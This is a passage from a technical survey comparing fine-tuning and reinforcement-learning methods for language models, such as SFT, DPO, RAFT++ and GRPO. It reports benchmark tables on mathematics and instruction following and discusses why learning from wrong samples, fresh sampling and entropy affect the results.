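where $\beta$ is 1 except in the sound steps of wrong solutions. If a quarter of the group is correct, a wrong solution normally has a weight of −0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, its sound steps have −0.125. A negative $\beta$ makes those steps more probable, which combines imitation and penalty within one solution. A further term keeps the model close to its starting point.

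They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that already reasons at length, with 66,208 solutions to 2,069 questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 49.6% | 66.1% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 62.9% | 50.8% | 64.6% |
| Equal penalty on all steps | 70.5% | 52.0% | 67.4% |
| Half penalty on sound steps | 72.2% | 54.4% | 68.5% |

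The reduced penalty improved the average by one point over an equal penalty. Performance first rose as $\beta$ fell below 1, then declined, but even at $\beta = -0.5$ it remained better than with an equal penalty.

The judges often disagreed about which steps were sound. Of the 118 million tokens in the wrong solutions, Claude accepted 65 million and the smaller model 38 million, but both accepted only 26 million. Requiring both to agree averaged 63.3% on the two AIME tests, compared with 62.8% for Claude alone and 63.1% for the smaller model alone. All three beat the 61.3% from an equal penalty, so the method doesn't seem to need very accurate labels.

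## How the methods compare in controlled experiments

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own method against baselines they set up themselves. Several studies instead run a range of methods on the same model with the same source of feedback. This makes it easier to separate three possible causes of improvement: training on fresh samples from the model as it changes, selecting better responses to imitate, and learning from the rejected responses. PPO and GRPO do all three, so their lead over SFT doesn't show which matters most.

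| Method | Fresh samples | Selects by reward or preference | Learns from rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No |
| SFT on preferred responses | No | Yes | No |
| Conditional SFT, Chain of Hindsight | No | Through labels | Yes, as labelled text |
| DPO | No | Yes | Yes, through the loss |
| RAFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO, GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the loss |

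DPO and SFT on preferred responses can train on identical pairs, for example, and differ mainly in whether the rejected response affects the loss.

### Instruction following in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made such comparisons cheap by using language models in place of human annotators. They began with LLaMA-7B after SFT on 10,000 instructions. That model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers flipped a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

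The score is how often annotators preferred a model's response to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 805 test instructions. Dubois and colleagues also trained some of the models on human choices and had people judge the results. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

| Method | Simulated annotators | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
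| SFT on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Conditional SFT | 32.4% | – |
| Quark (best samples only) | 35.6% | – |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1024, no further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair brought no improvement, and with human annotators it made the model worse. Choosing the better of two samples is weak selection, and noisy choices weaken it further. Expert iteration, which here works much like a round of RAFT, selects more strictly. It added 5 points with simulated annotators but only 1.4 with human ones, which is within the margin of error. It also fell short of best-of-1024, so the model didn't fully learn to match the responses selection could find. The original RAFT experiments showed a similar shortfall.

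The comparison between DPO and SFT on preferred responses is the best evidence in the table that rejected responses help. Both used the same pairs, and DPO scored 10 points higher. But conditional SFT also trained on the rejected responses, with a label in front, and came last. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may be important. DPO has none and still matched PPO with simulated annotators, so how a method uses the rejected response seems to matter more.

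Response length may explain part of the difference in scores in all of these comparisons. Both the human and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses, and responses averaged 278 characters after SFT, 570 with best-of-16 and about 637 after PPO.

### When fresh samples and penalties help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separately varied how recently the samples were generated and the use of rejected responses. They started with a toy problem with ten-token responses, each rewarded by the average reward of its tokens. The starting model rarely generated the best tokens in one version and often did in the other. They repeated this contrast in language models with one reward that was highest for the shortest possible response, which the model seldom generated, and another that was highest for responses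 close to the average length of 203 tokens.

They varied freshness by changing how many samples the model drew before updating, from 64 to 256, with one update per sample. Drawing fewer samples at a time keeps the training data closer to the current model. This led to faster progress and a higher reward when the best responses were rare, but made little difference when they were common.

Repeated rounds of sampling and training help find rare responses, because each round finds responses that the previous model would almost never have written. Suppose each of the ten tokens in a response is good with probability 0.1. All ten are good in only one response in ten billion, so no realistic dataset from the starting model will contain such a response. But the best of 16 samples has about three good tokens. If training on these best samples raises the chance of a good token to 0.29, the best of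 the next 16 samples has between five and six.

Learning from rejected responses showed the same pattern. DPO beat SFT on preferred responses when the target length was rare, and the two did about equally well when it was typical. In the toy problem, adding a penalty on rejected responses to best-of-$K$ fine-tuning made it perform as well as IPO, a close relative of DPO. DPO also raised reward more than SFT on preferred responses with AlpacaFarm's data and UltraFeedback. Fresh sampling and learning from rejected responses were complementary, since DPO on fresh pairs from the current model learned faster than ordinary DPO and also beat PPO on the tasks with rare targets.

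Penalizing rejected responses doesn't always make the preferred ones more likely. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, DPO made both less likely, so the probability went to responses that nobody had rated. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues think the results differ because UltraFeedback's pairs come from models of different abilities and are easier to tell apart. In both experiments, SFT on the preferred responses made preferred and rejected responses more likely, as *ORPO* had also found.

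### SFT, DPO and GRPO in later comparisons

More recent studies disagree on whether DPO beats SFT. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used a single codebase to train Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school math problems from GSM8K. SFT used the reference solutions, while DPO and its variants used pairs built from the models' own attempts. SimPO, one of those variants, averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and needs no reference model.

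| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Online RL (a version of GRPO) | 58.0% | – |

Learning from rejected responses appears to hurt small models and help large ones, but the table's strict scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected format. With looser scoring at 7 billion parameters, SFT's score rises by 3.9 points and SimPO's falls by 4.9, which cuts SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Every method also used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which is low for training adapters. Li trained the larger model with adapters, so SFT may have barely changed it.

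Li also compared 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original DPO after correcting for the number of tests. ORPO, whose loss includes the SFT loss, scored highest at 53.9%, close to the score of SFT alone. The choice of method mattered much less outside the training task, with the spread between methods falling from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.5 on MATH and a similar amount on general reasoning tests.

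In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), DPO did worse than SFT. The rejected responses had failed at least one requirement of the instruction but may have met others, so penalizing them could also discourage what they got right. Both methods again used the same learning rate, and the paper draws no firm conclusion.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicts what they remember. DPO improved this ability much more than the other methods did, while SFT improved it moderately and GRPO only slightly. The same GRPO runs did improve on their own measure, the question-answering test HotpotQA, where scores rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for one model and from 0.57 to 0.67 for a larger one. But the starting model seldom gave the passage's answer when it conflicted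 with the model's memory, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce, whereas DPO's dataset supplied examples of such answers.

This seems to contradict the finding that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare. The type of reward may explain the difference. In the toy problem and the length tasks, a sample could be slightly better than another and still far from the best, so there was something to select in every round. When an answer is either right or wrong, sampling doesn't help until the model produces a correct one.

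### RAFT++ and GRPO on mathematics

The most direct comparisons between filtering and reinforcement learning come from mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), who include some of RAFT's inventors, trained two models on about 860,000 problems from NuminaMath. In each iteration, they sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct solutions, while GRPO used all four.

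They also introduced RAFT++, which corrects for the fact that a batch serves for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the samples. Write $s_t$ for the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. For each kept response $y$ of $T$ tokens, RAFT++ maximizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(s_t,\ \text{clip}(s_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big),$$

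where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. PPO uses the same device for good and bad samples. With good samples only, the lower limit never matters, and each term simplifies to $\min(s_t, 1+\epsilon)$. A token's step is its usual SFT step multiplied by $s_t$, until its probability has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 0.5 contributes until it reaches 0.6, and one that started at 0.01 until it reaches 0.012.

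The scores below average three benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

The capped ratios added 3.8 points to RAFT on the Qwen model and 1.7 on the Llama model. GRPO, which also learns from wrong solutions, scored only another 0.2 and 0.8 points higher. With the ratios but no cap, RAFT did worse than the ordinary version. Staying close to the model that generated the samples therefore accounted for more of the difference between RAFT and GRPO than learning from wrong solutions did.

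### Entropy collapse

RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models. When entropy is low, a model's four samples are much alike, so filtering them yields little new training data. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong samples help mainly by keeping the model exploring.

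They tested this explanation by raising the upper limit in RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model. Entropy stayed steadier, and the model earned more reward late in training. The higher limit helps preserve variety because the limit restrains only less likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the original limit never affected it, but a token at 0.01 reached that limit quickly. This version still trained only on correct samples, so a model can keep some of its variety without being penalized for wrong samples.

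### Prompts on which every sample fails

Training on wrong solutions can also do harm. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, multiplies each sample's SFT step by its reward, which was +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one in these experiments. When all four solutions to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE makes each of them less likely and has no correct one to reinforce. GRPO skips such prompts because all the advantages are zero. Removing these prompts from REINFORCE gave the largest improvement in a series of tests on the Llama model, whereas removing prompts with four correct solutions made little difference by itself. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompts and did as well as GRPO.

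Xiong and colleagues infer that GRPO's main advantage is that it discards the harmful prompts, those with four wrong solutions. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives these prompts zero weight, but in their test this didn't earn more reward than plain REINFORCE. Discarding the prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless chance or some detail of the set-up lowered that run's reward. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that a final answer may be too coarse a basis for calling a whole solution bad, which agrees with the experiments on penalizing single steps.

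### Small models trained on 1,800 problems

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, calling negative feedback indispensable. They trained adapters for three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight solutions per problem and a limit of 512 tokens. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and following the required format earned 0.1. RAFT kept the highest-ranked solution to each problem. Another version of GRPO set every negative advantage to zero, so it learned only from above-average solutions.

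These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks in English:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.7% | 27.7% | 14.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| REINFORCE | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |

On the smallest model, reward and response length collapsed within 20 steps under both methods that ignored below-average solutions. The model began to give very short answers with no reasoning. It had scored 19.8% before this training, and RAFT cut that score by more than half. The other two models didn't collapse, although their answers gradually became shorter.

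Plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. The paper lists the fine-tuning settings (one pass through the data, batches of eight and a learning rate ten times that of the other methods) but doesn't identify the solutions the models imitated. They were most likely the written solutions that come with GSM8K. Those are short, and all three models had already learned to follow instructions, so imitating them at a high learning rate could have damaged existing skills. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 32.8% to 27.7%. RAFT's lead over plain fine-tuning on the two larger models is therefore little evidence of how filtering compares with SFT on good data.

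### Why the two studies disagree

The papers' conclusions differ more than their numbers. The next table gives GRPO's lead in points, first over RAFT and then over the closest method that also limits its updates but learns only from good samples. That method is RAFT++ in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and GRPO with only positive advantages in Carrino and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Study | Lead over RAFT | Lead over the limited version |
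|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Carrino and colleagues | 16.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Carrino and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Carrino and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Xiong and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Xiong and colleagues | 4.0 | 0.2 |

The gap is large only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. On the others, learning from wrong samples adds between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and differences that small could be due to chance. Carrino and colleagues weight every test equally in their averages, so a test with 40 problems counts as much as GSM8K, which has 1,319. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RAFT scores 25% on the small test and GRPO scores 20%. That is a difference of two problems, but it halves GRPO's overall lead.

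The collapse is probably due partly to model size, since a weaker model produces fewer good solutions to imitate. Yao and colleagues also found a gap of 1.7 points between RAFT++ and GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but none at 7 billion, when both methods used the same number of samples.

The rewards also differed. If all eight solutions are wrong, RAFT with the format reward still keeps one, and a short guess in the right format ranks above a careful attempt that breaks the format or runs out of tokens. GRPO has a similar weakness. If all eight are wrong and only one follows the format, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer. But GRPO also lowers the probability of guesses whenever another solution to the same problem succeeds, which the positive-only methods can't do. Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT filters out wrong answers, so it wouldn't learn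 to guess this way.

The two studies also use different versions of REINFORCE. Carrino and colleagues gave a wrong answer a reward of 0 or 0.1, so their version never directly lowers a response's probability, whereas a reward of −1 does. The missing negative signal may partly explain why they found that REINFORCE fails without a comparison to the group average.

Training length doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. Positive-only training was strongest early in the longer experiment, so a short run should have favoured it. The amount of data the model learns from at a time may matter more. An iteration with 1,024 problems averages over thousands of samples, while in a batch of 24 a few lucky guesses can have a large effect on the model.

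Both studies score single answers, which may hide a drawback of positive-only training. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on correct samples came close to one trained with GRPO when each had one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems when each had 256. Xiong and colleagues averaged scores over 16 answers per problem but did not count how many problems had at least one correct answer. They also sampled at a temperature of 1, which favours low-entropy models because they make fewer random errors. RAFT++ could therefore match GRPO's average score and still solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

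### Splitting the gap on a counting task

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tried to measure how much each cause contributes to GRPO's advantage, using Qwen3-4B-Base with adapters. Each problem was to select and transform numbers from a given range of whole numbers in several steps, then compute a result such as the sum or the median. Chaudhry fixed the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training and ran each main method three times. On each set of problems, Chaudhry tried nine settings for the filtering method but only one for GRPO.

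The central comparison used 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. These are the results on 300 new problems:

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Filtering samples from the starting model | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of filtering, each from the latest model | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Selection alone produced no gain on this measure. Fresh samples added 3.2 points, or about 30% of the 10.9-point gap between one round of filtering and GRPO. The remaining 7.7 points come from the other differences between the methods. GRPO learns from wrong samples, compares each sample with its group, refreshes its samples 300 times instead of three, and uses a higher learning rate and more samples. The experiment can't separate these effects, so 7.7 points is an upper estimate of what wrong samples contributed. The 3.2 points are also uncertain, since testing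 the same model on a different computer changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty did not give filtering most of GRPO's advantage. Chaudhry had predicted that it would, because GRPO learns nothing from problems on which all samples agree. Filtering on all 100 problems, including those always answered correctly or always incorrectly, scored 69.6%. With equal numbers of samples, GRPO still led filtering by 8.4 points on a set of easy problems and by 9.2 on a mixed set.

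Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of them and GRPO raised this to as much as 58%, while one round of filtering never got above 30%. This may be because filtering kept every correct sample, and only 595 of the 7,961 samples from the mixed set came from hard problems. Limiting the number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap.

Two control runs trained the model with GRPO on rewards that ignored correctness. Scored on the model's most likely answer, accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with rewards for using the right answer format. When Chaudhry instead sampled answers at a temperature of 1, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, a larger gain than filtering produced. Some of the large gains in other studies that score sampled answers may therefore reflect better formatting or less randomness. Formatting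 can't account for all of GRPO's improvement, because GRPO with rewards for correctness reached 70–77% on sampled answers. But it didn't enlarge the set of problems the model could solve, since the untrained model solved 98% of a test set within 64 attempts and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

The result is compatible with the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO. RAFT++ draws new samples in every iteration from a pool of 860,000 problems, whereas this baseline drew at most three rounds of samples for 73 problems. Chaudhry didn't run the obvious next test, which is filtering with new samples drawn as often as in GRPO.

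### Qwen models and the missing test of Chain of Hindsight

Most of the mathematical comparisons use Qwen models, and Li and Chaudhry used nothing else, as did Zhu and colleagues in their experiments on wrong samples. Xiong and colleagues and Carrino and colleagues each included one Llama model. The choice of model matters because the methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and Qwen models often start with strong mathematical ability. RAFT, which used only solutions the model had written itself, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 41.3% to 77.4% on one benchmark and the Llama model from 26.3% to 46.1%. A method that depends on the model finding good solutions unaided will look better on a model that is already good at mathematics than on one that needs to learn it.

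GRPO and RAFT ranked in the same order on Llama as on Qwen, but other rankings changed. REINFORCE beat both RAFT and PPO on the Qwen model and lost to both on the Llama model. Neither Llama model had more than 3 billion parameters, so the comparisons don't show how larger models from other families would behave.

None of these studies includes Chain of Hindsight. Its last direct comparisons with other methods date from 2023 and 2024, before GRPO became common, and gave conflicting results on whether it beats SFT. The most similar method tested here is conditional SFT in AlpacaFarm, which came last. But that baseline used single responses with a label and never showed the model a comparison, which is the part of Chain of Hindsight that its inventors expected to help. A fair test would train Chain of Hindsight, RAFT++ and GRPO on the same fresh samples from one model, and match the number of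 training tokens, since Chain of Hindsight repeats each response in several formats. Including conditional SFT would show whether putting two responses in one sequence helps more than labels alone.
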